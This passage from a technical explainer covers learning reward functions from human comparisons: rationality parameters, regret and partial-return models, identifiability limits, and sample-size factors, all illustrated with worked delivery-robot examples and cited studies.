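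$$\beta = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.42$$

The researchers then used this β to learn a reward function they had not given the person. They admit the method is hard to use in practice, since it requires someone to adopt a set of priorities on request.

Assuming too high a β makes the algorithm overconfident. Suppose the delivery robot is deciding between two possible penalties for crossing a lawn, one point and five points, and each minute costs one point. The true penalty is five. The robot asks about a lawn route that saves three minutes, and the person picks it by mistake. This answer favours the wrong penalty by odds of

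$$e^{2\beta} : 1$$

which is about 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.5, and 22,000 to 1 if β is 5. A correct answer to the same question would cancel the mistake in either case. Until then, a robot that assumes the higher β will drive across lawns with almost no doubt that the person approves.

Ghosal and colleagues prove the general version of this. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations, an algorithm used five answers to infer what a simulated person wanted in a small grid of coloured squares. Assuming β was 1 worked badly when the person was much less reliable than that, while fitting β first worked almost as well as knowing it. Assuming too low a β did much less harm than assuming too high a β, so they advise erring on the low side.

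That advice needs a qualification. Suppose the utility function subtracts exactly one point per minute, and a person picks the pavement over a lawn route that saves two minutes in nine out of ten answers. With β at 1, the best estimate of the lawn penalty is 4.2 points. With β at 0.1, it is 24 points, because the model assumes the person is less reliable and needs a larger penalty to explain such consistent answers. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function fits as well as any other at every β. This isn't true in general. If the person picked the pavement ten times out of ten, a larger lawn penalty would always fit better at any finite β above zero. In their experiments, the algorithm chose from a fixed set of 1,000 reward functions, which limited how far a low β could inflate the estimate.

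### Can β stand in for bias?

People also make mistakes that consistently go in one direction. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of these biases: caring too little about later rewards, paying attention only to the most intense moments, and overestimating the chance of good outcomes. They then fitted β as if the mistakes were random. They conclude that fitting β this way approximates many systematic biases well enough to improve the estimated reward function.

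The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Fitting β helped with the simulated people who were short-sighted or fixated on extremes, but not with the optimists. An algorithm given the exact form of the bias often did much better than the model with or without a fitted β. These are the paper's main results, and they come from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

When the researchers looked into why optimism was different, they found that the β that best described a short-sighted person was about the same whatever that person wanted, so a value fitted under one reward function still worked under another. For optimists, the best β varied from one reward function to the next. A close fit didn't guarantee success either. A fitted β described the behaviour of an extremely short-sighted person well, but it did so equally well under nearly every candidate reward function, so the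 true one didn't stand out.

Seven real people also each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for giving demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The study is small, but it suggests that β matters most when the questions are hard or the algorithm has to combine several kinds of feedback. An accurate β also helps an algorithm decide which question to ask next.

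### What are people judging?

The usual likelihood model scores a clip by the sum of the rewards within it, which researchers call its partial return. This ignores where the clip starts and where it leaves the robot. A car speeding towards a brick wall has lost nothing yet if the clip ends just before the crash, while a car that escapes with a scrape has already paid for the scrape. Partial return favours the clip of the car about to crash. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), use this example to argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They propose scoring each clip by its regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available:

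$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here V* is the most reward the robot can expect from a state onwards, and Q* is the most it can expect if it starts with a particular action. The best action has zero regret and every other action has positive regret. If chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to V* at the start of the clip, minus the reward in the clip, minus V* at the end. The probability of an answer still follows the logistic curve, but the person is now more likely to choose the clip with lower regret, rather than the one with higher reward.

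Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the future reward that the person expects:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

This V has no asterisk because it is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot loses one point for each minute and four for crossing a lawn. The door is four minutes away across the lawn, or ten minutes away by pavement, so the lawn route is better, scoring −8 against −10. A person watches two clips, each showing only the first two minutes of a trip. In one, the robot crosses the lawn and is two minutes from the door when the clip ends. In the other, it takes the pavement and still has eight minutes to go.

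| | Lawn clip | Pavement clip | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −6 | −2 | Pavement |
| Best reward still available | −2 | −8 | |
| Bootstrapped return, if the person knows the map | −8 | −10 | Lawn |
| Regret | 0 | 2 | Lawn |

With β at 1, a person who judges by partial return picks the lawn clip 2% of the time, and a person who judges by regret picks it 88% of the time. Suppose a person picks it, and the algorithm doesn't know the lawn penalty. If the algorithm assumes partial return, it treats the choice as evidence that the penalty is below zero, which would mean the person likes robots driving over grass. If it assumes regret, it treats the choice as evidence only that the penalty is less than six points.

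The problem would go away if the clips showed both trips all the way to the door. Partial return and regret always predict the same answers when the clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task, and involve no randomness.

When chance affects the outcome, a high partial return doesn't always mean the decision was good. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it may still have been a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the outcome or the decision, depending on how researchers train them and word the question.

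### The cost of a more realistic model

Computing regret requires solving the planning problem that comparisons had avoided, because V* and Q* depend on optimal behaviour under each candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues approximate V* by preparing a collection of policies in advance and recording how much of each feature every policy would collect from each state. For any candidate weights, the algorithm can then score all these policies quickly and use roughly the best score as its estimate of V*. The estimate is accurate only if the collection includes a policy that is close to optimal for those weights.

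The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely in tasks where they have little expertise. Suppose the person watching the delivery robot wrongly believes there is a fence on the far side of the lawn. They pick the pavement clip because they expect the robot to get stuck. An algorithm that uses the regret model and has the correct map would treat this answer as evidence that the penalty for crossing the lawn is more than six points.

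With bootstrapped return, the algorithm can attribute the choice to the mistaken belief instead. It fits two functions to the answers, one for rewards and one for what the person expects to follow from each state. Separating the two functions takes many comparisons of paths that end in different places. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side. The two people gave different answers, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

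It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to do this with reasonable accuracy, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same square, because the person's expectations then cancel out. Partial return would also give the right answer in that case, so a researcher who can choose clips that end in the same place may not need the second function. Marklund and Van Roy programmed both of their simulated people to judge by bootstrapped return, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people do.

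### How well the models fit real answers

Knox and colleagues compared partial return and regret using answers from people they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The task was to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move subtracted one point on ordinary road and two on brick, while coins added a point and roadblocks took one away. The researchers explained the scoring in dollars and let people practise driving. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

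Because everyone had learned the same reward function, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which predicted the answers better. Each model had one adjustable number, the scale of the rewards. On answers held out from fitting, the cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model gave the actual answers a probability of about 57% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret's advantage on any one answer is small, but over 1,812 answers it adds up to strong evidence. Neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a more promising position than it started in, which partial return can't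 explain.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and worked out the best policy for each. They called a policy near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

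Knox and colleagues helped partial return in this comparison by collecting a second batch of answers purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving. But the task was small, the map was fully known, and people had just learned the exact rewards. Regret would be much harder to calculate for a robot working from video, and people might be worse at recognising good decisions in a task they had never practised.

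### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that algorithms based on partial return have worked as well as they have. A companion paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023), tries to explain this by examining what such an algorithm learns.

The optimal advantage of an action is

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

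The optimal advantage function, A*, is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the negative of the sum of its advantages. So if answers follow regret, their probabilities have the same form as in the partial return model, with A* in place of the reward r. An algorithm designed to estimate the reward function will estimate the advantage function instead, and whoever trains the robot will use it as a reward.

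This often does no harm. Over a complete trip without any element of chance, the advantages add up to the total reward minus V* at the starting point:

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for every trip from that starting point, so the ranking of trips doesn't change. In the lawn example, the totals of −8 and −10 become 0 and −2. Marklund and Van Roy prove a version that also holds when outcomes are random. So a robot that uses a correctly estimated advantage function as its reward will still behave optimally, provided it works in the same environment.

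A change in the environment can break this. Suppose someone opens a gate that shortens the pavement route to five minutes. The pavement now scores −5 and the lawn still scores −8, so the robot should switch. But the old advantages are based on the lawn being the best way to the door. They are still zero for crossing the lawn and negative for setting off along the pavement, so the robot keeps driving over the grass.

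### Changing the answers to fit the model

When a model fits poorly, researchers usually look for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer. They taught people the rewards of the same delivery task, then used several methods to steer their answers towards partial return or regret.

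In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, but nobody told participants to use these numbers. Calculating them requires knowing the true reward function, so this method could never work in practice, but it tested whether people could be influenced at all. Each group had about 40 people.

Another experiment trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, which it gave plainer names such as "score so far". They practised on pairs of clips with feedback and then compared 50 new pairs without feedback. A follow-up trained people on the delivery task and then asked them about a space-travel task with different rewards. Both experiments had ten people in each group.

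The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question, with nine people in each group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which suggests judging by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which suggests judging by regret.

The table shows how many answers agreed with the target model, treating the model as noiseless.

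| Intervention | Target | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
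| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Every control group agreed with regret more than with partial return, which supports the earlier study but left less room to raise agreement with regret. Training people to use regret raised agreement by seven percentage points in the task they trained on and had no effect in a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a second task after such demanding training tired people, who did report more difficulty concentrating. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, although the drop could have been due to chance.

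Training people to give answers that fit the model could defeat the purpose of PBIRL if the goal is to find out what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their reward function, not the function itself. This reply has some merit because "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify whether to judge the outcome, the decision or the robot's prospects, so people have to choose an interpretation. A clearer question can make their answers easier to interpret without changing what they want. No method of asking is neutral, and the researchers cite earlier findings that people often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI system.

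But the participants were using rewards that the researchers had just taught them, so the experiments can't show that training leaves a person's own reward function unchanged. With real preferences, there would be no independent way to check whether training had clarified people's answers or replaced their judgement with a rule.

In a survey, people in the trained groups rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. This gives some reason to worry about training people to use partial return, which changed their answers more but taught them a rule they often disagreed with. Training people to use regret seems safer, though it changes their answers less because they mostly judge that way already.

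The groups were small, and the researchers removed many people for failing comprehension checks. In the training experiment, they removed nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 who learned about regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The interventions matter mainly for tasks with many steps. Most language model training treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between partial return and regret.

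When people's answers agreed more closely with the model, the reward functions learned from them were usually better. The exception was training people to use partial return in the original task. Their answers followed the model much more closely than the control group's did, but the reward functions learned from them produced near-optimal policies less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what can be learned from comparisons of partial return, even when people answer exactly as the model assumes.

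## How much of a utility function can comparisons determine?

Even unlimited comparisons, answered exactly as the likelihood model assumes, leave part of a utility function unknown. Two different utility functions can give every answer the same probability, and then no amount of data can distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. How much of a utility function is identifiable depends on what people compare and on whether they make mistakes.

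### The zero point, the scale and missing links

If three options have utilities of 1, 2 and 5, adding 100 to each leaves the differences unchanged. Bradley-Terry uses only these differences, so the probability of each answer stays the same. Comparisons therefore can't show whether an option is good or bad in itself. Someone choosing among three awful meals might give the same answers as someone choosing among three excellent ones. For language models, the unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, so a response that scores 7 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another.

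The scale is unknown too, because β multiplies every difference in utility. A careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can give identical answers. This matters when adding up several people's utilities. If the researcher sets β to 1 for everybody, careful people get larger estimated utilities and so more weight in the total, even if they care no more than the others.

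Third, comparisons cannot determine the difference in utility between two groups of options if nothing links the groups. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems only with poems and computer code only with code. Adding 10 to the utility of every poem would not change any of the answers. One reliably answered comparison between a poem and a program would link the two groups, as would a chain of comparisons through other texts. Without a link, a neural network still gives poems and code scores that look comparable, but the difference between the groups depends on how the network happens to generalise.

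If utility really is a weighted sum of features, very few links are enough. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show that with p features, comparisons among p + 1 suitable trajectories can in principle settle the reward for all trajectories. The delivery robot has two features, minutes and lawns, so three trips will do. Say that β is 1, the person picks the six-minute pavement trip over the four-minute lawn trip 95.3% of the time, and picks the lawn trip over the ten-minute detour 73.1% of the time. Those rates correspond to utility gaps of 3 and 1:

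$$2w_m - w_l = 3, \qquad -6w_m + w_l = 1$$

The only solution is −1 for each minute and −5 for each lawn. The solution is unique only if the trips differ in independent ways, which they don't if every lawn comes with a gate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that in practice nobody knows whether the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so real datasets need many more comparisons.

### People who never make mistakes

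A person who always picks the better option gives less information than one who sometimes makes mistakes. Utilities of 1, 2 and 5 lead to the same error-free answers as utilities of 1, 2 and 500. Such answers determine only an ordinal utility function, which ranks the options but doesn't measure how far apart they are. A cardinal utility function also gives the relative sizes of the gaps.

Rankings can determine more of a utility function when utility is a sum. If crossing a lawn is as bad as 4.3 extra minutes, a perfectly consistent person will cross one lawn to save five minutes but not to save four. They will cross ten lawns to save 44 minutes but not 42, which puts the penalty per lawn between 4.2 and 4.4 minutes. Longer trips would narrow this range further. But this assumes that crossing ten lawns is exactly ten times as bad as crossing one.

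### A constant added to every step

An unknown constant is a bigger problem when it is added to each step's reward. Suppose the robot's true reward is −1 per minute, and a learning algorithm adds 2, making it +1 per minute. Every two-minute clip gains 4 points, so the difference between any two such clips stays the same, and so does the probability of each answer. In general, adding c to every step adds nc to a clip of n steps, which cancels out when the clips being compared have equal length.

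Complete trips have different lengths, so they gain different amounts. The robot can deliver directly, circle the block for most of an hour before delivering, or give up after one minute for a penalty of 20 points.

| Plan | Length | True total | Adding 2 per minute | Subtracting 5 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly | 6 minutes | −6 | 6 | −36 |
| Circle, then deliver | 60 minutes | −60 | 60 | −360 |
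| Give up | 1 minute | −21 | −19 | −26 |

All three reward functions fit the comparisons of equal-length clips equally well. The robot should deliver directly under the true one, circle for as long as it can with 2 added, and give up at once with 5 subtracted. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in small grid worlds, where partial return performed catastrophically unless they worked around it.

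One workaround is to make every episode last equally long, so that the constant adds the same amount to every plan. Knox and colleagues suspect that this practice is common partly because researchers got poor results without it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes another workaround, which is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state where the reward is always zero. With this change, a five-minute clip in which the robot arrives after two minutes gains 2c, while a clip of five minutes on the road gains 5c. The constant therefore affects the answers and can be estimated from the data, provided the dataset includes clips of both kinds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that choosing suitable pairs of clips eases the problem in the delivery-van task. The regret model doesn't have this ambiguity, because a constant that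 changes the best policy also changes which clips have regret.

If each clip is a single step, the comparisons also can't determine the discount factor. Suppose a robot can collect either 6 points now or 10 points in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth 7.7 points now and the robot should wait, but with a factor of 0.85 it is worth only 4.4 and the robot should take the 6 points. Single-step comparisons show only that 10 points are better than 6, which is true with either discount factor.

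### Where the size of a difference comes from

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from choices between gambles. Their theorem, which *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* restates, requires four conditions. A person who prefers A to B must not also prefer B to A. If A is no better than B and B is no better than C, then A must be no better than C. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not reverse the preference between them. Finally, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be better than B and another must be worse. If a person's preferences meet these conditions, some utility function has an expected value that ranks all gambles as the person does. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

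The theorem suggests a way to measure utility. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person then chooses between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The value of p at which the person is indifferent is the utility of the middling outcome.

Bradley-Terry instead infers the size of a gap from how often people contradict themselves, so nobody has to consider a gamble.

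The two measures agree if a person's answers depend on expected utility plus random error with the same spread for every question. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, use this assumption to fit a utility function to choices between gambles. They fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which sets the unit of utility and lets them also estimate the size of the person's random error. They cite evidence that people choose consistently between gambles only about 75–85% of the time, so a method that allowed no errors would soon encounter contradictory answers.

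How often people choose the better option doesn't measure how much better it is when their mistakes have causes other than closeness in utility. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two corrections to a chatbot's response. One fixes an obvious spelling error and the other removes dangerous medical advice. People prefer the corrected version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as equally important. Those percentages don't help a developer choose between a model that spells better and one that gives safer advice.

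The disagreement is most serious for an agent that takes risks. Suppose a person prefers an on-time delivery to one that is an hour late in 95% of answers. They prefer the late delivery to one in which the robot hits a pedestrian in 99%, because they press the wrong key once in a hundred times. With β at 1, the gaps are 2.9 and 4.6. A robot that maximises this utility would take a shortcut to arrive on time as long as the chance of hitting someone was below

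$$\frac{2.9}{2.9 + 4.6} = 39\%$$

The person might put the acceptable risk at one in a million.

Even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right, a utility gap can be identifiable in theory but too large to estimate from any real dataset. To justify limiting the robot's risk to one in a million, the gap between a late delivery and an injured pedestrian would have to be about 2.9 million, and a person comparing the two would almost never make a mistake. After 10,000 answers without a mistake, a researcher could conclude only that the gap is probably above 8, which would still allow a risk of 27%.

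The theory also depends on β being the same for every question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some pairs than to others, so that β varies from pair to pair. An 88% majority could then come from a utility gap of 2 with β at 1, or a gap of 20 with β at 0.1. Any utilities that put the options in the right order fit the data perfectly, so the answers again determine only the order. If people also lean towards one option in a pair by default, the answers don't determine even that. Neither more answers of the same kind nor a bigger neural network can fix this, because the missing information isn't in the data.

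Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people directly how strong a preference is. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The test favoured the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that the amounts contain information about preference strength that the choices lack.

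### Learning from decisions under risk

People's choices between gambles can show how much worse one outcome is than another, even if those people make no mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a result of this kind for people whom a researcher only observes. Their running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a heart attack carries a loss of 1 − c. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it, so treatment is better whenever q is greater than c.

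So the doctor's priorities determine the level of risk above which they treat a patient. A doctor who treats patients above a 10% risk and sends the rest home has a c of 0.1 and regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if every patient is either plainly having a heart attack or plainly well, doctors with different priorities will make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can then recover c, however many decisions it is given.

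With uncertain cases, the number of decisions that guarantees an estimate within ε of the true c, with probability 1 − δ, is

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many.

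The method can work despite some bad judgement. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible, an algorithm can still recover c when it is given which measurements the doctor uses. Without that information, it needs more decisions, and the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

For the delivery robot, this suggests asking whether the person would accept a late delivery to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone, and then varying the odds. But the proof assumes that the algorithm has the true probabilities and that people maximise expected utility, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge they may not do. A person who can't picture the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million will not give a reliable threshold.

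### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An unknown part of the utility function matters only if it affects the estimate's intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general test. They work out which changes to the reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged, even if the data were unlimited, and which would leave the result of each use unchanged. A kind of data is sufficient for a use if every change that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

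One undetectable change is potential shaping. Suppose an algorithm adds three points when the robot reaches a fountain and takes three away when it leaves. Clips that end at the fountain look better than they should, but the total for any trip that passes through is the same as before. More generally, shaping gives every state a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

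where γ is the discount factor. Over a complete trip, the added terms cancel except at the start. The best policy is therefore the same with or without them.

The table combines the results of Skalse and colleagues with the constant-per-step problem. It takes β as known in the Bradley-Terry rows.

| Unlimited answers about | What stays unknown | Can this change the best policy in the same environment? |
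|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, Bradley-Terry | Rewards for impossible moves | No |
| Complete trajectories, Bradley-Terry | Shaping; rewards for moves the agent can never reach | No |
| Clips of equal length, Bradley-Terry | At least a constant per step | Yes, if episodes vary in length |
| Clips of any length, no mistakes | At least the scale, and sometimes everything but the order of single-step rewards | Yes, if chance affects outcomes |
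| Gambles over complete trajectories | Scale; shaping; rewards for moves the agent can never reach | No |

The top row looks surprisingly good because it allows comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, which show directly whether the step's reward is above zero. People would probably struggle to make such comparisons sensibly. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the Bradley-Terry results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

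Knox and colleagues give a simple case in which error-free answers lead to the wrong policy. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A person comparing the outcomes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their answers are the same for both prizes. If the person makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model, how often they make them depends on the size of the prize. With β at 0.1, they pick losing over playing safe 27% of the time. They pick playing safe over winning 25% of the time if the prize is 11, and 29% if it is 9.

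Comparisons from one city don't determine the rewards of moves that were impossible there, so a robot moved to a city with canals for the first time would have to guess how bad it is to fall into one. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations also can't distinguish reward functions that give each action the same average reward, because an expert's choices depend only on those averages. If an icy path makes the robot slip half the time, a penalty of 10 for slipping and a penalty of 5 for taking the path both average 5, and the expert behaves the same way under either. In a city where the robot slips only 10% of the time, the first penalty averages 1 and the second still averages 5. Comparisons can separate these two reward functions because a person can compare a clip in which the robot slips on the path with one in which it doesn't.

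### How many comparisons it takes

With a limited number of answers, some identifiable utilities are much easier to learn than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace the difference to two properties, margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap in utility between two options. Connectivity, λ, measures how well the pairs people compared constrain the utilities of the options that matter later. For any k above zero, the share of pairs that the fitted function puts in the right order is, with high probability, at least

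$$P(\text{margin} \geq k) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

where C shrinks as answers accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the utility function.

When the gap in utility between two options is large, an estimate can be some way off and still rank them correctly, but the size of the gap is harder to measure. Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 answers. Estimating a gap of 5 that precisely takes about 600, because the person picks the worse option only once in 150 answers. If a researcher only needs to know which option is better, a single answer at that gap is right 99.3% of the time.

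Comparisons can connect options strongly, weakly or not at all. λ is zero when there is no link, as with the poems and code that nobody compared. A long chain of comparisons is better than no link, but errors build up along it. If eleven options form a chain of ten equally uncertain links, the standard error of the gap between the two ends is more than three times that of a single link. Comparing the ends directly would reduce this error more than repeating a comparison in the middle.

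Pukdee and colleagues tested both ideas on 16 artificial items with known scores. Spacing the scores evenly, which enlarged the smallest margins without changing the order, made the ranking easier to learn from few comparisons. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee that it would be good.

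They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of chatbot responses and tested them all on held-out data from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

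SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback had large margins and fairly high connectivity, but it also had the advantage of matching the test. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite smaller margins and lower connectivity, so these two factors don't account for all of the differences. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people.

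## What is learned when the answers do not fit the model?

When no utility function can reproduce people's answers, the fitting procedure still returns one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, fitting Bradley-Terry finds the utility function whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair of options weighted by how often it appears in the data. The estimate therefore depends on both what people prefer and which questions the researcher asked.

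### The nearest model

Let p be the real probability that people prefer A to B, and q the model's prediction. "Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Fitting Bradley-Terry minimises the sum of these divergences over all pairs, each multiplied by the number of times people compared that pair.

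The sum can reach zero only if we can assign each option a positive number so that the odds of preferring one option to another equal the ratio of their numbers. In the earlier worked example, where people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they would have to prefer A to C 90% of the time.

Suppose they prefer A to C only 60% of the time. The majority still ranks A first, B second and C third, and nothing about this is irrational, but no set of utilities produces all three percentages. The table shows the Bradley-Terry fit, with β at 1 and U(C) at 0. The columns have the same real shares and differ only in the number of questions about each pair.

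| | Real share | 10 answers per pair | 100 about A and C, 10 about each other pair | 100 about A and B, 100 about A and C, 10 about B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(A) | | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| U(B) | | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.63 |
| A over B | 80% | 67% | 61% | 76% |
| B over C | 70% | 57% | 51% | 35% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 62% | 64% |

Extra answers about A and C move the prediction for that pair towards 60%, and the predictions for the other pairs get worse. B's utility falls from 0.28 to 0.04, although nobody changed their mind about B or answered a new question about it. In the last column, C ranks above B, although 70% of people prefer B to C. This happens because most of the answers in that column are about A, which beats B easily but C only narrowly.

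A researcher can easily check the model's fit by refitting it with some pairs weighted more heavily. If Bradley-Terry is right and there are many answers, the estimated utilities should barely change. With few answers, a shift may be due to chance. Even if the model were exactly right, thirty answers would show a misfit as large as the one in this example about one time in eight. With three hundred answers in the same proportions, chance would not plausibly explain the misfit.

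Other definitions of "nearest" give other utilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) converts each win rate to log-odds and finds the utilities that fit these best by least squares, weighting every pair equally. In the example, this gives 1.01 for A and 0.24 for B, however many questions people answered about each pair. The drawback is that a pair with ten answers counts as much as one with ten thousand. The method also has to adjust any win rate of 0% or 100%, because the log-odds would be infinite.

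More data doesn't remove the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on two artificial datasets that had the same nearest Bradley-Terry model. Only the first dataset actually followed that model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the utilities learned from both datasets approached the same target. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second.

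Some ways of building a dataset guarantee that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. One is to have one program write good responses and another write bad ones, pair their outputs independently, and always label the good program's response as the winner. A response's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio between the good program's probability of writing it and the bad program's. The model is unlikely to fit exactly if the winning response is an edited version of the losing one, because the two are then not independent. In the two-program dataset, the utilities describe only the programs, so a perfect fit doesn't show that they describe what anyone wants.

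### Hidden differences between people

A group's answers can fail to fit the model even if each member's answers fit it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the utility function. Examples are the identity of the person answering, the day of the week, the instructions the person received, and a passing error of judgement.

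The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps most students slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

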